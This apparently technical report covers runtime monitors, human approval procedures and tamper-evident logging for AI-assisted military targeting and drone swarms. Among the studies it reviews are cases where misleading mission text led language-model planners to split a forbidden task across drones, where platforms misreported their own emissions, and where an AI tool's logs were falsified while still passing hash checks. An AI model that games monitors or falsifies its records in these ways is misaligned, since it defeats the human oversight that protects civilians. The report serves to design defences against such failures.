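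Engineers call the wider approach runtime assurance. Its main attraction, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), is that the safety mechanism can be much easier to verify than the main controller. Engineers don't have to verify the safety mechanism again when the main controller changes, which suits AI models because vendors update them often. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

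*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the simple controller doesn't have to do everything the complex one does. A surveillance drone's simple controller might only be able to circle or fly home. The equivalent for advisory software is to show the contact and its evidence without a recommendation.

The monitor has to intervene before the vehicle reaches a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit the wall but can no longer stop in time. If a vehicle can brake at *a* metres per second squared and is *d* metres from a boundary, its speed *v* towards the boundary is safe only if

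*v*² ≤ 2*ad*

A drone that brakes at 4 m/s² and is 50 metres from a protected area must approach at no more than 20 m/s to be able to stop before reaching it. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the limit falls to about 18 m/s.

US F-16s have carried a runtime-assurance system since 2014. It predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

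Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler version on a modified F-16, in fourteen scenarios over five flights. Their software blends the pilot's command with a safe manoeuvre, and gives the manoeuvre more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. Pilots tried to break through a geofence (a boundary set in software) and altitude limits, but the software kept the aircraft within them. In some tests, the load on the aircraft slightly exceeded its limit because the software used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds. Engineers can allow for such errors by setting the limit a little lower, but the software then intervenes more often.

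These systems have flown, so the evidence for them is much stronger than for the swarm monitors, which researchers have tested only in simulation. The flown systems also have an easier task, because an aircraft can measure its altitude, while no instrument directly measures whether a building is a school.

### When the monitor shares the model's mistake

A monitor that relies on the model's labels will not catch the model's labeling mistakes. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 contacts as type A, but 20 of them are type B, which the system is forbidden to act on. If the monitor reads the same labels, its rule against acting on type B stops none of the 20, even if the monitor's code is proven correct.

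*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a program that enforces ethical rules using information from the autonomous system's own perception. If the system misidentifies a person as an object, a rule about people may never apply. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a similar limit for AI-proposed changes to cloud computing systems. Its gate enforces the approval procedure, but judging what a change means remains probabilistic and depends on calibration.

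A second copy of the classifier would probably share its faults, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours different algorithms or types of sensor. Suppose the monitor also holds every contact inside a protected area, and its map of these areas covers 14 of the 20 mislabelled Bs. If a different type of sensor then recognises half of the remaining six, three Bs still get through. Both checks will also hold some real As.

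The most dependable prohibitions don't require the monitor to identify the contact. At Minab, a monitor that checked the site against the official database would have found a military label and let the case proceed. A monitor that required a recent observation would have held the case without having to identify the building as a school.

| Prohibited condition | What the monitor reads | Can a wrong label hide it? |
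|---|---|---|
| The contact is in a protected area | Signed map and measured position | No |
| The newest observation is too old | Collection date and the monitor's own clock | No |
| Nobody has validly approved this action | Signed approval with an expiry time | No, but the label may have misled the approver |
| The contact may be a forbidden B | Fused estimate from the classifiers | Yes |

These checks can also be wrong, since a map may omit a new school or a database may contain a wrong date. Rules about place and time are also imprecise. A 500-metre limit around every school in a city might put nearly every contact there on hold, including real threats. The owner can narrow such a rule, but the narrower it is, the more the system relies on the classifier.

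### Rules that only a whole swarm can break

Some rules concern a total or a combination that no single machine can measure on its own. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, July 2026) reports simulations of three drones and a ground vehicle on a surveillance mission. The four platforms shared an emissions budget, which limited how much they could transmit in total. In one version, each could send up to 500 bytes and the swarm up to 900. If each sends 300 bytes, all four obey their own limits, but their total of 1,200 exceeds the swarm's limit.

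In the main scenario, misleading text in the mission data led the language models planning the mission to divide a forbidden task among the platforms. Each platform's monitor reported that the platform was complying. A monitor that combined these reports found three breaches of the mission's rules, including one of the emissions budget, and identified the platforms involved.

#### What the 0.96 and 0.50 measure

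In a separate test of the emissions rule alone, Kekatos and colleagues simulated 400 missions with true totals spread evenly between 500 and 1,300 bytes, and added a random error with a standard deviation of 60 bytes to each platform's reading. They assessed how well the readings separated missions above the 900-byte budget from those below it using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen mission above the budget has a higher reading than a randomly chosen one below it. A perfect measure scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The sum of the four readings scored 0.96, but a single platform's reading scored 0.50.

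Four independent errors of 60 bytes give the sum a typical error of 60 × √4 = 120 bytes. With totals spread over this range, that error should produce an AUC of about 0.96, which matches the result. Less noise would have raised the AUC, so the score doesn't predict how well the check would work with real radios.

The 0.50 is more surprising. Kekatos and colleagues say it arises because one platform can't observe the swarm's total. But if the platforms had divided each total equally, one platform's reading would have scored about 0.86, because it would have risen and fallen with the total. The 0.50 therefore depends on how the simulation divided the emissions. It still supports adding up all the readings, because there is no reason to expect a real swarm to divide its emissions equally unless someone makes it do so.

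#### When reports are missing

Kekatos and colleagues also simulated the loss of reports. With every report present, an ordinary central monitor found all three breaches. When they jammed one drone, the monitor found only one breach and falsely reported all clear on the other two rules, because the drone's evidence never arrived. An improved version numbered the reports to reveal gaps and used a separate clock to detect when a platform stopped reporting. It found the same breach but reported "unknown" for the other two rules. It couldn't recover the missing evidence, but reporting "unknown" gives a commander a reason to hold.

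A shorter time limit lets the monitor detect a silence sooner but causes more false alarms. Over 300 simulated missions with irregular communications, a two-second limit caused about 2.9 false alarms per mission. A five-second limit caused about 0.5 and detected jamming after roughly four seconds. A ten-second limit caused none but took about nine seconds. To avoid releasing actions based on old reports before a silence is detected, an enforcement monitor should require a fresh report from every platform whose data the rule needs.

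A check can sometimes give a definite answer even when data is missing. If the reports received total more than 900 bytes, the swarm has broken the limit, however much the platform that didn't report sent. If three platforms report 500 bytes in total and separate hardware limits the fourth to 300, the total can't exceed 800, so the swarm has kept within the limit.

Reports can also be false. In a further test, the platforms reported sending 800 bytes in total, but a separate radio receiver measured the 1,200 they had actually sent. A monitor should therefore use an independent meter where it can, because a platform's own software can alter what the platform reports about itself.

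#### From detecting a breach to preventing it

The monitor in this study reports breaches and leaves the response to people. It raises the alarm when an event completes the breach, which is too late to prevent it. An enforcement monitor has to add each proposed action to the total before allowing that action. It must also handle requests that arrive together. If the total is 800 bytes and two platforms each request to send 100 more, either request alone fits within the limit, but the two together exceed it.

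Dividing the budget in advance solves this problem for totals. If each of four platforms has a quota of 225 bytes, they can't exceed 900 together, and each can enforce its own quota without a radio link. But a platform that needs 300 bytes has to stop at 225, even if the others have bytes to spare. Platforms can transfer unused quota safely if the giver lowers its quota before the receiver raises its own. A lost message then wastes part of the budget but can't cause the swarm to exceed it.

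Quotas don't work for rules about combinations or sequences, such as a rule that allows two actions separately but forbids them together. To enforce these rules, the monitor needs the combined record and has to hold the action if that record is incomplete. A jammed swarm will therefore often have to wait. Processing time is a much smaller problem. In Kekatos and colleagues' tests, checking a swarm of 1,000 platforms took 1.2 milliseconds. A report typically reached the monitor in 3.7 milliseconds, or in 42 milliseconds when the link dropped a tenth of the messages.

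All four platforms were simulated, even in a test with real autopilot software. Kekatos and colleagues warn that their perfect scores come from controlled experiments and don't measure accuracy in operation. A monitor also detects only the combinations written into its rules.

#### Trust between members

*SHIELD* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty to decide which members of a swarm to trust and when to involve a person. Its measure, vacuity, is high when little evidence supports an estimate. The usual formula divides the number of possible labels by that number plus the amount of evidence. With three labels, no evidence gives a vacuity of 1, and 27 units of evidence give 3 ÷ 30 = 0.1. Vacuity stays at 0.1 even if the evidence is split evenly between two labels, so it measures unfamiliarity rather than conflict in the evidence.

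SHIELD uses vacuity to adjust the trust between drones, detect intrusions and refer ambiguous cases to an operator. It can also isolate drones that behave inconsistently. Wasif and colleagues simulated surveillance by swarms of 8 to 32 drones under six classes of attack. SHIELD detected over 80% of compromised drones, with a false-positive rate below 15%, and needed 53% fewer human interventions than the systems they compared it with.

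These rates are good enough for monitoring but not for a barrier. In a swarm of 32 drones with 4 compromised, a system with 80% detection and 15% false positives would find about three of the compromised drones, miss about one, and wrongly flag about four of the 28 healthy ones. Low trust in a drone is therefore a good reason to hold its proposals, but the system should never release an action that a rule forbids, even when trust in the drone is high. Before relying on the 53% reduction, an owner should have people review a sample of the cases that the system no longer refers, to see whether they would have decided any of them differently.

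## Showing doubt to the person who approves

An enforcement monitor can compare dates, distances and signatures with fixed limits, but it can't detect when a case within every limit still looks wrong. The approver has to make that judgement, often knowing only what is on the screen. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of people who work with drone swarms in disasters, points out that what operators see is already "filtered, fused, scored and prioritised". Whoever designs the display therefore decides which doubts the approver can weigh.

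### What the screen must show

Suppose the system recommends treating a contact as an A. The contact meets the 90% minimum for an A and is within the 5% cap on a forbidden B. The approver needs at least the following information.

| Item | Example | What the approver can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Probability and its basis | A, 94%, from one camera image and one independent radar scan | Have these sensors been tested in this weather? |
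| Strongest alternative | B, 3%, forbidden | What would a B look like in this image? |
| Age of the key evidence | Image two minutes old; site's function last observed five days ago | Could the contact have moved, or the site changed? |
| Dissent | One dispute, closed last week: an analyst thought it was a B | Did the new evidence answer the objection? |
| Not checked | North side of the building, which no sensor covered | Should a sensor look there first? |

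A less likely alternative can matter more than the most likely one. If "something else" has a 4% probability and B, a forbidden target, has 2%, the screen should show both, because mistaking a B for an A does more harm than mistaking "something else" for an A.

Designers can easily leave out the "not checked" row, because a check that never ran produces no output. The software needs a fixed list of expected checks so that it can show which ones have no result. When the system abstains and refers the case to a person, the screen should show the reason for abstaining instead of a recommendation.

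The "refuse" and "look again" buttons should take no more effort to use than "approve". If approving takes one click and refusing takes a written explanation, a tired approver has a reason to approve.

### Numbers, words and ranges

Intelligence staff often express probability in words. *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) describes NATO's standard five-step scale, which runs from very likely to very unlikely. NATO standardised the wording because analysts interpret free-form phrases differently. A separate three-step scale records how confident analysts are in their judgement, given the quality of the sources. Keeping the two scales separate helps the approver, who can tell from "likely, low confidence" that one new report could change the answer.

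Words still hide differences that matter. If the bottom step covers everything below 10%, a 9% chance of a forbidden B becomes "very unlikely", although it is nearly twice the permitted 5%. A number avoids this problem but can look more precise than the tests justify. In the earlier haze example, a stated 93% would pass the 90% minimum, but the tested range of 85% to 96% shows that the true figure may not. Even when shown the range, a hurried approver may look only at the end that supports the decision they already favour.

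Doubt expressed in words can be hard to interpret. Nitzl and colleagues asked German soldiers and experienced analysts to judge statements about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria. Almost all the analysts called one possibility "highly unlikely", while soldiers working without AI on average called it "unlikely". It is hard to tell from the words alone whether the two groups disagreed about the evidence or about what "unlikely" means.

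That experiment did not compare display formats, so it can't show which leads to better approvals. An owner could test this by showing separate groups the same cases, with uncertainty expressed in words, numbers or ranges, and counting how many wrong and right recommendations each group rejects. A sensible starting point is a number with its tested range beside it, plus the standard word for use over the radio.

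### From review time to a rate limit

A single team handling a thousand approvals in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each. Twenty teams working in parallel would handle 50 approvals each, with about 29 minutes per approval.

Even 29 minutes is optimistic, because it assumes every team reviews cases around the clock. If handovers, breaks and other duties leave 70% of the time for reviews, each case gets 20 minutes. If the teams also refuse one recommendation in five, they have to review 1,250 cases to approve 1,000, which leaves 16 minutes for each.

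The owner should work in the other direction, starting with the time a proper review needs:

maximum recommendations per hour = teams × share of time spent on reviews × 60 ÷ minutes per review

With 20 teams, a 70% share and 30 minutes per review, the limit is 28 cases an hour, or 672 a day. If two teams must review every case independently, it falls to 336 a day. The software that releases recommendations to the screen should enforce this limit, so that when more contacts arrive, the queue gets longer and the reviews don't get shorter.

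The queue needs a limit as well, because evidence ages while a case waits. If an image may be at most an hour old at approval and the review takes 30 minutes, a case with a new image can wait no more than 30 minutes. The teams finish 14 cases in that time, so any case further back in the queue will need a fresh image before its review starts.

To choose the minimum review time, the owner can run exercises with planted errors. Suppose reviewers find 50% of the errors in 5 minutes, 80% in 15, 90% in 30 and 91% in 60. Thirty minutes is then a reasonable minimum, because reviewers find almost no more errors in twice the time. A rate limit would work better than a countdown that disables the "approve" button for 30 minutes. With a countdown, people could open several cases at once and wait, and a clear case would take as long as a difficult one.

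Complex files may need much longer. The experienced analysts in Nitzl and colleagues' study took an average of 3 hours and 49 minutes on a task that the soldiers had to finish in 30 minutes. Borghoff and colleagues used a scripted supervisor in their Guarded Swarms simulations, so they could not measure how long a real person takes or how workload affects the decision.

Some threats leave too little time for a proper review. An approver with four seconds can't examine the evidence, so the owner should treat such a system as autonomous and set its limits in advance, even if a person still presses the button.

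### Automation bias

More time helps only if approvers use it to question the recommendation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. In an error of omission, people fail to act because the software raised no alert, as when a detector marks only four objects and nobody looks for the fifth. In an error of commission, people follow the software's wrong advice.

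People can also reject good advice from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. A display that only makes approvers more suspicious of the machine could therefore lead them to override it when it is right.

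Greater accuracy can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera, who reported in 2016 that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 contacts and approvers catch 80% of the mistakes, so 10 get through. A better version mislabels only 10, but approvers trust it more and catch only half, so 5 get through. The upgrade cuts the classifier's mistakes by 80% but the approved mistakes by only 50%.

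#### What the experiments found

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. Each cadet identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The cadets were less prone to bias than 702 demographically similar members of the public from nine countries, who had done the same experiment earlier. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was also better calibrated.

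This result is encouraging, and military training may explain it, though Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that. The cadets were volunteers from one country. They also took the survey after the public did, so they may have been more used to AI. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and an officer reviewing the fiftieth case of a shift may behave differently.

The experiment by Nitzl and colleagues counted results from 29 soldiers aged 20 to 33 on a master's course in intelligence, although Borghoff and colleagues cite it as a study of military intelligence analysts. The soldiers had 30 minutes to answer questions about the gas attack using 50 news articles. Fourteen used an AI tool that answered questions and summarised texts, and the other 15 used an ordinary keyword search. The researchers scored both groups' answers against those of seven experienced analysts.

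The AI group scored 18.2 points on average and the other group 11.5. The AI group's probability estimates were also closer to the analysts', but it was no more confident in the sources. The tool helped most with short factual answers and made no significant difference on questions that needed longer, more argumentative answers. It also got two trick questions wrong. The correct answers were "none" and "nothing", but the search always found a passage that seemed to fit. Nitzl and colleagues designed the experiment to measure the tool's usefulness, not how readily soldiers accept its mistakes, so it is weak evidence for or against automation bias.

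Advice can influence people whether it comes from a machine or a person. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. They then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers to sacrifice to save civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answers, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of these 30 changed their answers again.

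Every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their minds simply because the researchers asked again. The dilemma was also moral, and people may be harder to sway about what an object is than about whom to save. Still, the second reversal suggests that the latest recommendation influenced the cadets considerably. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing considerations together, which supports showing the strongest alternative beside the recommended label rather than on a later screen.

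Time pressure probably adds to the problem. According to Borghoff and colleagues, Hermanns and Teubner found that it leads people to use mental shortcuts and makes them worse at telling correct AI answers from faulty ones, especially in complex tasks. Some military experiments give people very little time to decide. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making during Human-AI Interaction*, participants playing drone operators had either 15 or 4 seconds. Such a test may suit air defence, but it can't show whether 30 minutes is better than 15 for reviewing a fixed site.

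#### Measuring it in one's own staff

An owner can borrow Kahn and colleagues' design for an exercise. Approvers first record their own identification without seeing the system's, then see its recommendation and decide. Suppose the system is wrong in 40 of 200 cases. Approvers initially identify 30 of those 40 correctly but switch to the system's wrong label in 12, so automation bias has reversed 40% of their correct answers. If approvers are initially wrong in 32 of the 160 cases the system gets right, and keep their answer in 8, they have rejected good advice in 25% of the cases where they needed it. The owner needs both figures because training that lowers one may raise the other.

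Recording an independent answer first could also work as a safeguard in operations. It takes extra time, so the owner might require it only for a random sample and for cases where a forbidden label is a serious alternative.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew. According to Fox News, one aircraft was American and the other British. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, investigated Patriot's performance and published a short summary of its classified report.

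The system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Patriot's job in that war was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, but it had no assigned role against aircraft. The wrong labels therefore made aircraft that the crews had no reason to attack look like urgent threats.

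The crews had little they could use to challenge a label. The Board describes a largely automatic operating protocol and operators "trained to trust the system's software". The coded radio system for recognising friendly aircraft worked very poorly, as many exercises had already shown. Other radars and aircraft did not share their data reliably, so a battery could be "very much alone". Its closest link was to its battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that was weak. The public summary lists the displays among the things that were poorly suited to the conditions, but doesn't describe them in detail.

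Engineers had designed Patriot for heavy missile attacks, against which automatic operation made sense. In Iraq, its batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, which was about one per 20,000 sorties but 18% of the 11 targets in the Board's account. A crew that saw "missile" on the screen needed to know how rare missiles were compared with friendly aircraft.

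The Board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, but said there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents. To correct the operating philosophy, it recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. SpaceNews summarised the finding as too much autonomy. The Board also wanted a repaired recognition system, better shared awareness and safe return corridors for aircraft.

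Those other measures matter because a crew facing an apparent missile has very little time. Giving the crew more control doesn't help much if its only evidence is a wrong label. With a safe corridor, people decide in advance where a missile label needs extra confirmation, so nobody has to work it out in the last few seconds.

### Whether approval amounts to control

Witnesses raised the same concern on 16 September 2026, at a congressional hearing on military AI held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two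 other institutes, but none from the Pentagon or a vendor.

Longo describes how an organisation can turn a principle such as human oversight into a procedure, and then into a prompt on a dashboard. The operator keeps the formal responsibility but may lose any practical chance to interrupt or disagree, and tends to get the blame when something goes wrong. At Minab, where commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data, people had formal authority to stop the strike and did not use it.

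The opposing argument is that if machines gather and sort the evidence, people can spend the time they save on checking it. The Pentagon's AI chief told Congress in May 2026 that Maven had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours (Stanley, 2026). The Australian Army Research Centre describes a similar division among military ethicists. Optimists expect object-recognition tools to reduce civilian casualties and mistakes made under time pressure, while pessimists fear that soldiers will feel less responsible and show less restraint.

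The same software can lead to either outcome. Suppose a team used to spend five hours gathering evidence for each case and one hour checking it, and software cuts the gathering to 10 minutes. If the team still handles one case every six hours, it can spend 5 hours and 50 minutes on checking. If its commander now expects 12 cases in six hours, each gets 30 minutes, leaving 20 for checking. Stanley's figure shows that the process became faster, but not whether the time for checking each case rose or fell.

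Outsiders can easily get review times wrong. According to Kahn and colleagues, early reports were probably incorrect in claiming that Israeli operators had only seconds to assess each person suggested by Lavender, a system for finding suspected combatants. They attribute the way Israel used the system to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If they are right, longer reviews would not have solved the problem, because a careful reviewer applying a lax standard still approves doubtful cases.

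To settle the dispute for a particular network, investigators would need to know how long each check took, how many cases each team handled and what share of cases were refused, both before and after the software arrived. They would also need to know whether the reviews caught mistakes, which they could measure by planting errors in exercises. The Australian Army Research Centre has designed similar experiments in which people decide whether to shoot in simulated scenarios, with or without AI vision software.

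Suppose approvers accept 95% of correct recommendations with or without the new software, but accept only 20% of wrong ones with it and 90% without it. With the software, their approval would be much stronger evidence that a recommendation is correct, with a likelihood ratio of 4.75 instead of about 1.06, and the optimists would be right about that network. If the results with and without the software were swapped, they would support the witnesses.

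The number of cases matters too. A headquarters that approves 100 cases a day and gets 4% wrong makes four mistakes a day. If better software and longer reviews cut the error rate to 1%, but the headquarters now approves 1,000 cases a day, it makes ten mistakes a day.

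## Recording enough to reconstruct each recommendation

A decision record holds the inputs, versions, probabilities, rule checks and human actions behind one recommendation or abstention. Someone who was not there can use it to work out how a contact was labelled an A and who had a chance to object. Investigators can learn how long an approver spent on a case, or whether the screen showed the chance of a B, only if the network stored this information at the time.

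Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, in some uses from December 2027, though the Act exempts purely military systems. As Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. Zhao wants operators to name the policy, the period, the records and who or what writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict before anyone opens a log. For example, "a person approves everything" is too vague to check, but if the approval server's log is complete, an auditor can check the claim that in March an officer approved every recommendation under rule set 18 before its evidence expired.

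### The record, field by field

In this example, the system gave the contact a 94% probability of being an A and recommended treating it as one. Stored intelligence gave even odds of an A, and two independent sensor reports each multiplied those odds by 4.

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Fingerprints of one image and one radar scan, with their times and storage locations | Which picture did the model read? |
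| Evidence records | Site entry 52, version 7 | Had a correction arrived by then? |
| Versions | Classifier 4.1, fusion program 2.3, rule set 18 | Did an update change the result? |
| Probabilities | Before fusion: A 50%, B 25%. After: A 94%, B 3% | At which step did the doubt shrink? |
| Rejected alternatives | B; "look again", ranked second | What else could the system have recommended? |
| Rule checks | Age of observation: 5 days, limit 6, satisfied | Which checks passed narrowly? |
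| Abstentions | 14:01, image blurred; ended at 14:03 by a new image | Did the new evidence address the reason for abstaining? |
| Screen | The values and warnings visible without a further click | What could the approver have known? |
| Human actions | Case opened 14:05:10, image opened 14:05:40, approved 14:21:02 | How long was the review, and what did it include? |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 32 bytes for a file of any size, and changing a single pixel in an image produces a different code. Fingerprints keep the record small, but nobody can rebuild an image from one, so the network must also keep the original image for every contact that led to a recommendation or an abstention.

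*Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, stores the result of each rule check as well as the overall outcome. The overall outcome alone would not show that a case passed nine checks comfortably and the tenth with only an hour to spare.

An approval, like a release, should name the contact, the evidence and the rule version, and it should be stored in a system that the recommending software can't alter. A logged click proves only that a button was pressed from somebody's account. In Zhao's constructed example, an AI agent's own chat window logs that a user confirmed an email, but the separate server that issues permissions holds no approval for that recipient and attachment.

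The enforcement monitor should release an action only after permanent storage confirms that it has saved the record. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) studies this kind of confirmation for individual policy decisions. If storage fails, the monitor holds the action, since nobody could reconstruct it later. An abstention doesn't have to wait for confirmation.

### Logging abstentions and waivers in full

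A network that logs only approvals can make an unlikely identification look likely. Suppose five independent looks at a contact produce one report of "A", with a likelihood ratio of 4, and four reports of "not A", each with a likelihood ratio of ¼. Starting from even odds, the five reports together give odds of 1:64, or a 1.5% chance that the contact is an A. If the log contains only the look that led to approval, an investigator will calculate an 80% chance.

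Gaps in a log are also ambiguous. If there are no entries between two and three o'clock, no contacts may have appeared, the system may have abstained on all of them, or someone may have switched it off. Each abstention therefore needs its own entry with the reason, the measured value, the limit and whatever later ended the abstention. A short "running, no cases" entry every minute shows that the system was on when no contacts appeared. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a safeguard for robots controlled by language models, records acceptances, rejections and approval decisions in the same log.

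The log entry for each waiver should give the rule and the reading that failed it, as well as the name, reason and expiry time that every waiver needs. Suppose 400 cases went ahead, 100 of them under a waiver. If the waivers are in somebody's email and the log records only "released", all 400 cases will appear to have complied, even though 100 had failed a rule.

### Making later changes visible

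After a serious mistake, the people who run the system may want to alter its log. A hash chain makes this harder by including each entry's predecessor in its fingerprint:

fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(fingerprint of entry *n* − 1, contents of entry *n*)

Suppose entry 2 gives the chance of a B as 3%, and someone changes it to 0.3%. The entry no longer matches its fingerprint. If they replace that fingerprint too, entry 3 no longer matches its own, and so on to the end of the log. If the fingerprints are computed with a secret key, nobody without the key can repair the chain. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), a keyed chain exposed all 500 attempts to edit, remove, reorder or forge entries.

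Those attackers did not have the key and did not cut entries off the end. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a log for biosecurity screening, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so if someone deletes the last hour of entries, the rest still passes the check. Whoever controls both the log and the key can also rewrite everything and compute a new chain.

The remedy is to send the latest fingerprint and the number of entries to a body outside the operating unit. A digital signature on the fingerprint shows which machine's key signed it, and the outside copy makes it possible to detect later changes to the entries it covers. Entries added since the last copy could still disappear unnoticed, so sending copies more often leaves fewer entries at risk. *AuthGuard-R* suggests sending one after every privileged action in high-risk uses.

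A Merkle tree lets one fingerprint cover a whole batch of log entries. Software hashes the fingerprints of, say, 1,024 entries in pairs to get 512, and repeats this until one fingerprint, the root, remains after ten rounds. To prove that an entry belongs to the batch, the log's owner supplies the entry and ten other fingerprints, which total 320 bytes. The investigator recomputes the root from these and compares it with the outside copy, without seeing the other 1,023 entries.

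| Protection | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Someone changed or removed an entry inside the log | A complete rewrite, or a missing end |
| Merkle tree | This entry belongs to that batch | A rewrite, unless an outsider holds the root |
| Signature | A particular key signed this fingerprint | Use of a stolen key |
| Outside copy | The log existed by then and has not changed since | Changes to entries made after the last copy |

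*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes giving the root to the machine's vendor, the algorithm's provider, the operator, the insurer and the regulator, so that none of them can rewrite the log alone. For a military network, the holders might be an inspector general, a military prosecutor and the operating command. Logs may be needed decades later, so the holders should re-sign old roots with a newer method before the original becomes weak.

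### An unaltered log can still be false

None of these methods shows that an entry was true when the machine wrote it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, demonstrated this with an AI coding tool whose control program logs the model's work. They made the program falsify its log as it ran, leaving out a model's reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The hash chain still passed its check in all 28 runs.

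Logs can be incomplete without bad intent. In 19 of 28 runs, another coding tool, which Dai and colleagues ran exactly as released, refused some of the model's requests and logged neither the requests nor the refusals. Careful reading is not a reliable way to catch problems in a record. When groups of three people read records, the majority identified only 37% of those with one alteration as altered, and wrongly identified 10% of the unaltered ones as altered.

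Adding a second record worked far better. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of everything that passed between the program and the model, then checked the ledger and the program's log against each other. In one set of runs, with rules fixed beforehand, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 clean records. These were coding tasks in a sandbox, where the ledger captured all the traffic. A jammed swarm will have gaps in both records, so more of the comparisons will be inconclusive.

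In a kill web, the enforcement monitor, the approval server and the radio gateway can each keep an independent log. If the monitor released a recommendation that is missing from the planner's log, the planner's log is incomplete. If the planner logged a request that never reached the monitor, the request may have been lost or the entry may be false. Zhao recommends the verdict "undecidable" when the record needed to settle a claim is missing, and treats the missing record as a separate failure. Without these rules, an operator could lose an hour of logs and still report no violations.

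Even two matching logs prove only what the machines exchanged. Both may contain "A, 94%" for a contact that was a B, and finding the error requires the original image or other evidence about the object. A log also can't show what an approver understood. Longo warns that audit trails may demonstrate control only on paper. This is a particular danger if officers learn to open every image for a few seconds because the log records whether they opened it.

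### Replaying a decision

To replay a decision, investigators run the stored inputs through the stored version of each program and compare the results with the record. A mismatch may mean someone altered an entry, an input is missing, or the machine was running a different version from the one it reported.

A small mismatch can come from rounding alone, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. If a machine keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it first adds the two 0.4s to get 0.8, the total rounds to 101. Graphics processors, which run most AI models, add thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests they process together.

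A tiny difference can change one word of a language model's output and then everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one request produced 80 different outputs, even though the model was set always to choose the most likely word. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites another in which a model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by up to 9% across 12 hardware and software set-ups.

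Much of this variation disappears if the record includes the settings needed to repeat the calculation. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got bit-for-bit identical results after fixing the chip type, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work between chips. The exceptions came from a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Most of these settings stay the same throughout a mission and can be recorded once, while the batch size adds one number per calculation. Cankaya also reproduced the results of several chip types on an ordinary processor, which would help if the original hardware no longer exists.

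Engineers can instead remove the rounding problem by running the model in whole-number arithmetic, where the order of addition does not affect the result. Karim (2026) ran models this way in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, and a small language model gave identical output on two kinds of processor. Its first choice matched the ordinary version's at 509 of 512 positions, and the other three were near-ties. Converting an existing classifier this way could therefore change how it classifies a few borderline contacts, so testers should treat the converted version as a new model.

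Hidden inputs can also make a replay's output differ from the original. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's software silently inserted the current date into every request, which alone could change more than a third of the outputs when a test ran past midnight. The record must therefore include the exact input the model received, after all templates and automatic additions. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) recommends recording live outside data, such as a weather report, and feeding the stored value into the replay, though this can't show that the report was right.

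#### Setting the tolerance

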